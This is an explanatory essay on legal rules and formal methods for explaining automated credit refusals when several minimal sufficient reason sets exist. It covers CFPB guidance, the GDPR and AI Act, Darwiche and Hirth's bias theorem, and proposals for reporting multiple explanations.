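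Some loan refusals have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. For automatic refusals, the CFPB commentary gives bankruptcy and being a minor as examples, and requires the lender to disclose the specific factor that caused the refusal. It doesn't cover an applicant who is both bankrupt and a minor. If the lender mentions only her age, she may wait until she is 18 and then be refused again for the bankruptcy.

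Two CFPB circulars dealt with refusals by algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must state the specific reasons for a refusal even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and warned that using another company's model doesn't excuse them. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe the real one.

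On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the bureau said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review. Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

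In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Its binding text doesn't mention a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether one existed. The Court of Justice addressed the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company could meet this requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

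For the refused loan applicant, the result of this test depends on which changes the lender tries. If the lender changes one entry at a time, only income makes a difference, so savings and the guarantor appear irrelevant. If it also changes entries in pairs, it finds that savings and a guarantor together would have secured the loan. The judgment doesn't specify which combinations a company has to consider.

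Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponement arguably doesn't change the date for Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section on remedies. But the right may have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

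None of these rules covers cases where several sets of reasons are equally good. The ban on leaving out a principal reason comes closest, but "principal" could refer to the reasons in one set or in all of them.

### What the freedom to choose allows

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. Engineers who debug their own model want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it prefers one that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that because no explanation is uniquely correct, the bank can choose one that suits it without anyone noticing. It can shape the explanation by choosing the explanation method and its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary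 and, for some methods, the reference data.

Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's prediction by a model that used 12 features to predict income. Exact SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the highest score to the ninth. That example involves a choice between methods. With the loan rule, the lender still has a choice after fixing the method, the criterion and the reference distribution and finding the exact optimum. Bordt and colleagues recommend inherently interpretable models where society is unwilling to give the company any discretion. But the loan rule is a single line and its refusals can still have two explanations, so its simplicity helps only if the lender publishes it.

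The choice matters most when the lender would rather not state one of the features. Suppose marital status replaces the guarantor in the rule, so that savings count only if the applicant is married. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by marital status. A single applicant with low income and low savings again has two smallest explanations, {income, savings} and {income, marital status}. The lender can send her the first, which is true, sufficient and as short as possible, and she will have no reason to suspect that marital status plays a role.

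An honest lender can still treat applicants unequally. If greedy deletion tests savings before the guarantor, it returns {income, guarantor}, and if it tests the guarantor first, it returns {income, savings}. Two applicants with identical files could therefore receive different reasons if someone reordered the columns between their applications. One might start saving while the other looks for a guarantor. If neither raises their income, the lender will refuse both again.

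A lender that always prefers to cite savings would at least treat these two applicants equally, but its letters would mislead anyone who used them to learn how the model behaves. Suppose that 2% of applicants have high savings, half have a guarantor, and the three features are independent. The missing guarantor then belongs to a smallest explanation in about half of all refusals, but only about 1% of the letters mention it, because the lender cites it only when savings are high. More than a third of random samples of 100 letters would not mention a guarantor, and a reviewer who saw such a sample could easily conclude that the model doesn't use that feature.

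### When a refusal depends on a protected feature

Darwiche and Hirth define bias in terms of protected features, which should not influence a decision. A decision is biased if changing protected features alone, one or several at once, could reverse it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. They prove that

a decision is biased if and only if every minimal sufficient set contains at least one protected feature

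To prove this in one direction, suppose that some minimal sufficient set contains no protected feature. Changing only protected features leaves that set unchanged, so the decision can't change and isn't biased. In the other direction, suppose the decision isn't biased. Then the unprotected features together guarantee it, and removing unnecessary ones leaves a minimal sufficient set with no protected feature.

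They illustrate the theorem with a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. Bob is a man with good grades and a rich hometown who failed the exam, so his minimal sets are {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her sets are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. Her admission is not biased, because the first set contains no protected feature.

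The college could give both of them the same explanation, {grades, hometown}. It is correct for each, but only one of the decisions is biased, and this set alone doesn't show which. Testing the protected features one at a time wouldn't detect the bias in Bob's case either, because he would still be admitted unless both his sex and his hometown were different.

Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal sufficient set that contains a protected feature. Because the set is minimal, it no longer guarantees the decision once its protected features are removed. Some input therefore matches the remaining features but gets the opposite decision. Giving that input the set's protected values restores the original decision, so two inputs that differ only in protected features get different decisions.

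| One minimal sufficient set that the applicant receives | Is this decision biased? | Is the classifier biased? |
|---|---|---|
| contains no protected feature | no | cannot tell |
| contains a protected feature | cannot tell without the other sets | yes |

The lender that counts savings only for married people benefits from the first row. Under this definition, its refusal of the single applicant is not biased, because it would also refuse a married person with low income and low savings. The notice "income, savings" proves this, but it does not show that among applicants with low income and high savings, only married ones get the loan. If the applicant builds up high savings and applies again, she will be refused again, and {income, marital status} will be her only minimal set. This second refusal is biased, and any sufficient explanation of it must include marital status.

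The lender could still omit marital status from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, imagine a bank that tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got a loan with an income of €100,000. That can be true even if a man with her actual income would also have got the loan. Asher and colleagues argue that a fair explanation must expose such a bias as well as resolve the person's confusion. In their example, changing either income or sex alone reverses the decision, so both are indispensable, and every sufficient set contains them and would have exposed the bias.

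Using sufficient sets to show that a decision is biased requires a complete list of them. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) warns that this is impractical because their number can be exponential. An auditor who can query the model can more simply keep the unprotected features fixed and try every combination of the protected ones. Bob has two yes/no protected features, so this takes three extra queries. Bordt and colleagues likewise argue that auditors would usually do better to test decisions directly than to test explanations.

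If the lender replaces marital status with a feature that closely tracks it, such as having a joint bank account, changing marital status alone no longer affects any decision. Under this definition, an auditor using the theorem or the queries would then find no bias unless they also treated the substitute as protected.

### In defence of a short notice

One can reply that an explanation based on any sufficient set is true of the model. The model will refuse an applicant with low income and low savings whether or not she has a guarantor, so the lender isn't lying when it tells her so. This is an advantage over explanation methods that only approximate the model. If the concern is discrimination, one sufficient set without any protected features is enough to show that the individual decision is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

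But the applicant is likely to infer more from the notice than sufficiency implies. She may think that the listed reasons were the only ones, or that changing them is both necessary and enough to get the loan. If a lender requires both a high income and high savings, {income} is sufficient to explain the refusal of someone who has neither, but she would still be refused if she raised only her income. A notice could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that other reasons would also have led to a refusal.

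A lender might also defend a shorter list for its brevity, since a long one can obscure the reason an applicant could act on. The CFPB commentary reflects this concern in advising against more than four reasons. All three features in the loan rule fit within that limit, so brevity doesn't justify omitting one. More complex models can exceed the limit: in the decision trees that Audemard and colleagues trained on lending data, there were typically more than four indispensable features, though several can be conditions on the same entry. If more than four distinct entries remain, a lender that follows the advice must choose which indispensable ones to omit, and the notice is no longer a sufficient set.

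The lender could also commit to a fixed selection rule, such as always mentioning savings before the guarantor. Applicants with identical files would then receive the same reasons, and nobody could tailor a letter to a particular applicant. But whoever writes the rule would still choose which reasons applicants see. The lender that counts savings only for married people could adopt the sensible-sounding rule that financial reasons come first, and every applicant with low income and low savings would then receive the notice that omits marital status.

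### Why explanations may not be enough to contest a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse from contestation. A refused applicant seeks recourse when she accepts the decision and asks what to change to get the loan next time. If she believes the decision is wrong, she can contest it, but she needs evidence to overturn it. They argue that common explanation methods provide little of this evidence, even when the applicant has sound intuitions about how lending should work.

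For example, suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the model would approve someone almost identical to the applicant, and suppose people that similar ought to get the same decision. One of the two decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. The conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, and most models make errors somewhere. A similar conclusion applies to Anchors, a method that searches for conditions under which the prediction stays the same with high probability for nearby inputs. These conditions are close to a probabilistic sufficient set. If they overlap enough with conditions that should guarantee approval, the model must be wrong about some nearby case, but not necessarily about the applicant.

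They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Conflicting models.** If 30 of 100 models with equal support would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, they estimate that a model chosen in the same way has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that an entry was wrong and that the model reaches a different decision with the correct value.
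- **Information the model did not use.** The applicant provides further facts that would change the assessment of whether she will repay.

An applicant who receives only one set of reasons may not know which other data to check for errors. Suppose her notice says "income, savings" and she proves that the lender recorded her savings wrongly. The lender corrects the entry but refuses her again, because her income is still low and she has no guarantor on file. If the lender had also overlooked her guarantor, correcting both entries would reverse the refusal, but the notice gave her no reason to check the guarantor entry. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that applicants see all the data used about them and be able to test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. For the loan rule, seven alternative inputs would be enough to show the decision in every possible case.

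Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to such evidence. It lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, and in the 2023 SCHUFA case the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring. Lenders could object that training many models is expensive and that open access to a model may reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that the right to contest is almost meaningless without such evidence, and question whether a lender that can't support that right should automate the decision.

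Freiesleben and colleagues consider decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standards and set aside ethical objections such as discrimination. Explanations are more useful for showing discrimination, because a complete list of minimal sufficient sets is enough to establish that a decision is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. The applicant doesn't have to show that she would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the lender and the applicant have opposing interests, which Bordt and colleagues consider typical of a refused loan.

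## Proposals for reporting a prediction that has several explanations

A lender that finds several valid explanations for one decision can choose one by an extra rule, report them all, combine them into scores, or report how often its search returns each one. The approved applicant from the loan rule, (1,1,1), is a simple test case because she has only two minimal sufficient sets, {income} and {savings, guarantor}. As before, we assume each feature is independently 1 with probability 1/2.

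| Proposal | Report for the approved applicant |
|---|---|
| most probable set | {income} |
| the user's own ranking | the set she prefers, or both |
| one representative of each group of equivalent sets | both sets, since they are not equivalent |
| a sequence of shrinking sets | for example, all three features, then {income, savings}, then {income} |
| complete reason | income, or savings and guarantor |
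| list with a necessity score | both sets, with a joint score of 1 |
| feature scores | for example, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 |
| frequencies over random deletion orders | {income} 2/3, {savings, guarantor} 1/3 |

### Choosing one set by a second criterion

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, first find the sets of at most k features that give the highest average prediction. If several sets tie, they choose the one whose values are most common in the data, because they consider it the most realistic.

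With a cap of two features, four sets guarantee the applicant's approval. The method returns {income}, because half of all applicants have a high income and only a quarter have any given pair of favourable features. If 20% had a high income, 60% had high savings and 60% had a guarantor, it would return {savings, guarantor}, which 36% of applicants would have. The explanation can therefore change with the population, even if the rule and the applicant stay the same.

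The second criterion can also produce ties. If exactly a quarter of applicants had a high income, {income} and {savings, guarantor} would be equally probable. A set can even tie with a larger set that contains it, because adding a feature may leave the probability unchanged. If everyone with a high income had a guarantor, {income} and {income, guarantor} would be equally probable. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing the most probable set ensures that it is minimal, because adding a feature never makes a combination more probable, but that does not rule out a tie with a larger set.

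When the model outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, average predictions rarely tie exactly, so the second criterion rarely affects the choice. Wang and colleagues tested their method on census data with 11 features. The chosen sets had 2.99 features on average with a cap of three, and 3.96 with a cap of four. Adding a feature evidently almost always raised the average prediction a little, so a shorter set rarely tied for the highest average. They mention that one could instead set a minimum average prediction and choose the simplest and most likely set that reaches it, but say that a good threshold is hard to pick.

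The search requires a model of how the features are distributed. For n features, sets of at most k features and a beam of b candidates, it evaluates the average prediction at most about n·k·b times. For images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with a cap of 30 pixels and a beam of five, it took 347 seconds per image on 16 threads. A narrow beam can miss the most probable set. With the 20% and 60% figures above, a beam of one would keep {income} after the first step, because income alone guarantees approval. The search could then only add features to that set, so it would never reach {savings, guarantor}.

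Another option is to let the applicant rank the sets, as Watson and colleagues do. If she is indifferent between her two minimal sets, their definition keeps both, but their algorithm skips any candidate once it has accepted another that is at least as good, so she would get only the set it tested first. Ranking sets by whether one contains the other avoids this problem, because two different sets can't each contain the other. The algorithm then returns both of her sets.

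Cooper and Amgoud discard sets only when known constraints make them redundant. Their strictest version, which keeps one representative of each group of sets that cover the same possible inputs, is the only type of explanation they study that has all seven properties they consider desirable. Suppose people have a high income exactly when they have both high savings and a guarantor. Then {income} and {savings, guarantor} cover the same applicants, and the definition requires one of them but doesn't specify which. In the worst case, finding one representative is no harder than finding one minimal set that passes their coverage comparison.

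### A sequence instead of a single set

A minimal sufficient set can contain too little for a person to judge the model. *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021) gives the example of a medical newsgroup message that a neural network assigned to a newsgroup about cars. Deleting words one at a time, as long as the predicted class stayed the same, eventually removed them all. The empty set was therefore sufficient for the prediction, but it explained nothing about the mistake.

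One proposal is to report a sequence of sufficient sets that starts with the complete input and shrinks step by step. Each step minimises the sum of three terms: a penalty for losing the original class, a penalty on the total size of the remaining values, and a penalty for moving far from the previous step. No value may increase, so features that have disappeared cannot return. Rerunning an ordinary sparse method with a stronger penalty doesn't ensure this, because different features can appear each time and the set can grow.

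For the approved applicant, the sequence might go from all three features to {income, savings} and then to {income}, or it might drop income first and stop at {savings, guarantor}. It can't include both minimal sets, because each set in the sequence is contained in the one before it. The reader therefore learns more about one explanation but not that another exists. The method also has four settings to tune for each dataset, although the same settings can then be used for new inputs.

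Luss and Dhurandhar also ran a user study in which participants had to work out from the explanations which model had classified a handwritten digit, and they report that many did so correctly. This result supports showing people more than a minimal set, but it doesn't establish whether alternative explanations help, because the sets were nested and so weren't alternatives to each other. Participants in the study of structured attention graphs saw alternative regions, but together with other information, so neither study isolates the benefit of seeing several explanations instead of one.

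### One formula for all the reasons

The complete reason, introduced by Darwiche and Hirth, joins all the minimal sufficient sets with "or". For the approved applicant, it is

income OR (savings AND guarantor)

This is the lender's entire rule, but for most applicants the complete reason is narrower. For someone with a high income and high savings but no guarantor, the complete reason is "income". Both applicants could receive {income} as their smallest explanation, but their complete reasons show that only the first would keep her loan if her income fell.

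The complete reason is unique up to logical equivalence, meaning any two correct versions are true of exactly the same applicants. One can also write the approved applicant's formula as (income OR savings) AND (income OR guarantor), where each bracket contains one of her minimal contrastive sets. Darwiche and Ji call these sets "necessary reasons".

One can compute the formula without first listing the sets. Suppose a diagram of the loan rule tests income, then savings if income is low, then the guarantor if savings are high. As a formula, it approves anyone who meets

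income OR (NOT income AND savings AND guarantor)

Darwiche and Hirth process such a diagram in two steps:

1. Wherever the diagram branches on a feature, add the case in which both branches lead to approval, so that the feature's value doesn't matter. At the income branch, this adds "savings AND guarantor".
2. Delete every part that requires a value the applicant doesn't have. Here this removes the part that begins with "NOT income".

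The result is the applicant's complete reason. Without the first step, only "income" would remain, and {savings, guarantor} would be lost, as happened when greedy deletion started from the features on her path through the tree.

Both steps take time proportional to the size of the diagram, however many minimal sets there are. For the committee with eleven unanimous votes, a diagram with 36 decision nodes is enough, and the complete reason, "at least six of these eleven yes votes", covers all 462 minimal sets.

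Darwiche and Ji give a direct formula for decision trees with numerical features and any number of classes. If a tree compares a measurement with the thresholds 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, they treat the measurement as one feature with four ranges. This avoids a source of inflated counts in Audemard and colleagues' experiments, which treated conditions on the same input value as separate features.

The formula can also show the smallest number of changes that would reverse the decision. In the form their method produces, one counts each feature as 1, adds the counts for parts joined by "or", and takes the smallest count among parts joined by "and". For income OR (savings AND guarantor), this gives 1 + min(1, 1) = 2, the size of {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Listing all the shortest contrastive sets takes time polynomial in the size of the formula and the number of sets. Finding even one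 shortest sufficient set is hard in the worst case, though their algorithm for it was fast in experiments.

A complete reason can be difficult to read. Darwiche and Ji describe Luna, whom a college admits. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. Four minimal sets of three facts each would secure her admission, and her complete reason is that she

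- passed the exam or has good grades, and
- passed the exam or has work experience, and
- comes from a rich hometown, and
- has applied before, or has good grades, or has work experience.

Few applicants would work out from this formula that good grades, work experience and a rich hometown are enough together. Its "or"s also make it hard to fit into a notice that has to list principal reasons.

When features have more than two values, the formula doesn't specify which new value would help. In another of their examples, a college rejects an applicant whose features include a medium grade average and a failed essay. Grades and essay form a contrastive set. Passing the essay would secure admission if the grades also rose to high, but not if they fell.

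The larger obstacle is that the model must be expressed as a diagram or a suitable logical circuit. Checking whether a set is sufficient is fast in that form but coNP-complete for neural networks, so no conversion can be fast for every network unless P = NP. The complete reason is therefore practical mainly for decision trees and other models small enough to convert.

### A list with a measure of what it covers

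Watson and colleagues return a list of minimal sets with a sufficiency score for each and one cumulative necessity score for the whole list. Necessity here has yet another meaning. It is the probability that at least one listed set is present, given that the outcome occurred:

cumulative necessity = P(at least one listed set is present | approval)

They leave open which cases this probability covers. In many of their experiments, they start with a reference input and copy some of the original input's values into it. If the reference is a refused applicant, (0,0,0), and all eight selections of the approved applicant's three values are equally likely to be copied, the rule approves five of the eight mixtures. Four of these five include her income, so {income} has a necessity score of 4/5. Two include both her savings and her guarantor, so {savings, guarantor} scores 2/5. Every approved mixture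 includes at least one of the two sets, so together they score 1.

For the applicant with a high income and high savings but no guarantor, every approved mixture includes the high income, so {income} scores 1. A lender that reported only {income} to both applicants could therefore add the score, and the first applicant's 4/5 would show that the approval had another explanation. This works only because the mixtures contain each applicant's own values. If the score were measured over random applicants, {income} would score 4/5 for both, since one in five approved applicants has a low income and qualifies through savings and a guarantor.

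A list of several explanations can be shorter than a single explanation from another method. Watson and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and gave it the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". Anchors returned six of the seven words as its condition for the negative prediction. Their method returned two explanations of one word each, "choose" and "even", either of which was enough for that prediction.

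To guarantee a complete list, the procedure considers every set of features, so the computation doubles with each additional feature. The paper reduces each email in a spam dataset to ten components, such as the sender and the subject line, instead of treating every word as a feature. Watson and colleagues regard the limit on the number of features as an advantage, because people can't keep many explanations in mind at once. That is a fair reason to prefer coarser features, but they don't help if a prediction still has thousands of minimal sets, as many of the trees' predictions did in Audemard and colleagues' experiments.

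### Turning the sets into scores

Long lists have led researchers to combine minimal sets into one number per feature. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, use the share of minimal sets that contain the feature. Biradar and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, propose three scores, including the Deegan–Packel index from the theory of voting power. With m minimal sets, it is

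index of feature i = (1/m) · sum of 1/|S| over the minimal sets S that contain i

Each minimal set is worth one point, split equally among its features, and a feature's index is its average share over all the sets. Income gets the whole point from {income} and nothing from {savings, guarantor}, so its index is 1/2. Savings and guarantor each get half a point from {savings, guarantor} and none from {income}, so each has an index of 1/4.

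The Shapley value uses a feature's effects on the average prediction instead of the minimal sets. Adding income raises that prediction from 5/8 to 1 if nothing else is kept, from 3/4 to 1 if either savings or the guarantor is kept, and not at all if both are. The standard weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

Shapley value of income = 1/3 · 3/8 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 0 = 5/24

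| Score | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of minimal sets | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The choice of score and, for the Shapley value, of reference distribution determines each row uniquely. But income is as important as savings in the first row, twice as important in the second and two and a half times as important in the third. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their scores is the only one that satisfies a certain list of properties. Someone still has to decide which list is appropriate, instead of choosing between the explanations directly.

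None of the scores shows which features work together. The shares for {income} and {savings, guarantor} would be the same if the minimal sets were {savings} and {income, guarantor}. The other two scores would change in that example, but all three can fail at once. Suppose an applicant has a high income, high savings, a guarantor and collateral, and compare two rules:

- Rule A approves anyone with income and savings, or with a guarantor and collateral.
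- Rule B approves anyone with income and a guarantor, or with savings and collateral.

Under both rules, every feature has a share of 1/2, a Deegan–Packel index of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 9/64. But if the applicant lost both her income and her savings, Rule A would still approve her and Rule B would refuse her. Although the scores are unique, she can't use them to work out whether she would still be approved.

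Scores based on minimal sets also leave out anything that counts against the outcome. If an applicant has a high income but neither savings nor a guarantor, her only minimal set is {income}, so savings score zero on the first two measures. The Shapley value of savings is −1/24, because knowing that savings are low makes approval slightly less likely when nothing else is known.

Computing the first two scores exactly requires all the minimal sets, or at least a way to count them. An incomplete list can give misleading scores. For example, if a search stopped after finding one of the approved applicant's sets, the shares would be (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1), depending on the set. The exact Shapley value can be computed without the list, but this requires the average prediction for every combination of features.

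### Reporting how much the answer varies

Hwang and colleagues argue that reporting one run of SHAP isn't enough. They recommend repeating the computation, summarising how feature rankings change between runs, and comparing those changes with the changes between artificially randomised rankings, so that readers can judge whether the variation is large.

Explanations vary more from run to run on some datasets than on others. In one test, each prediction of a neural network was explained five times, and the feature with the largest average score was identified. That feature ranked first in about 96–97% of the runs on two small datasets, but in only 70% on a larger credit dataset. Applicants in the small datasets could therefore reasonably rely on the leading reason in a single report, while those in the larger one could not.

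One run of explanations for 9,000 test cases from the credit dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 10 seconds per case. Five runs would take five days, which is a long time for an experiment, but a lender could explain a single refusal five times in under a minute.

Stable results aren't necessarily better. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing SHAP's background data with a few cluster averages greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, on the credit dataset, the three highest-ranked features often differed substantially from those obtained with the full background data. Greedy deletion with a fixed column order is an extreme case because it always returns the same set.

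A lender could apply the idea to feature sets by deleting features in a random order on each run and reporting how often each set appears. For the approved applicant, {income} would appear in two thirds of runs and {savings, guarantor} in one third. Five runs would find both sets about 86% of the time. With eleven unanimous votes, five runs would almost always return five different sets. This would show that the explanation is far from unique, but would leave at least 457 sets unseen.

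These frequencies reflect the search procedure more than the model. {income} appears more often because more deletion orders lead to it, not because the approval depends on it more. Another search procedure could give different frequencies for the same prediction. The lender should also report whole sets, because listing frequencies of 2/3 for income and 1/3 each for savings and the guarantor would again hide that the last two support the approval only as a pair.

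With enough samples, SHAP scores converge to the unique Shapley values, but the split between {income} and {savings, guarantor} stays at two to one however many runs the lender makes. If the search estimates gaps from random draws, increasing the number of draws can help distinguish a near-tie from an exact tie, because it should reduce variation from a near-tie but not from an exact tie.

The Jaccard distance is the measure used by Hwang and colleagues that applies most directly to feature sets. It is one minus the fraction of all features in the two sets that appear in both, so it equals 1 for {income} and {savings, guarantor}, which have no features in common. Measures of ranking don't apply, because the features in a set have no order. The randomised baseline would also have to change, perhaps to random sets of the same sizes.

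Agreement between runs can't establish that an explanation is unique. For the approved applicant, five runs with random deletion orders all return the same set about 14% of the time, and a lender that relied on this agreement would wrongly conclude that she had only one explanation. For yes/no features, the test for a single minimal set can determine whether the explanation is unique wherever checking sufficiency is feasible.
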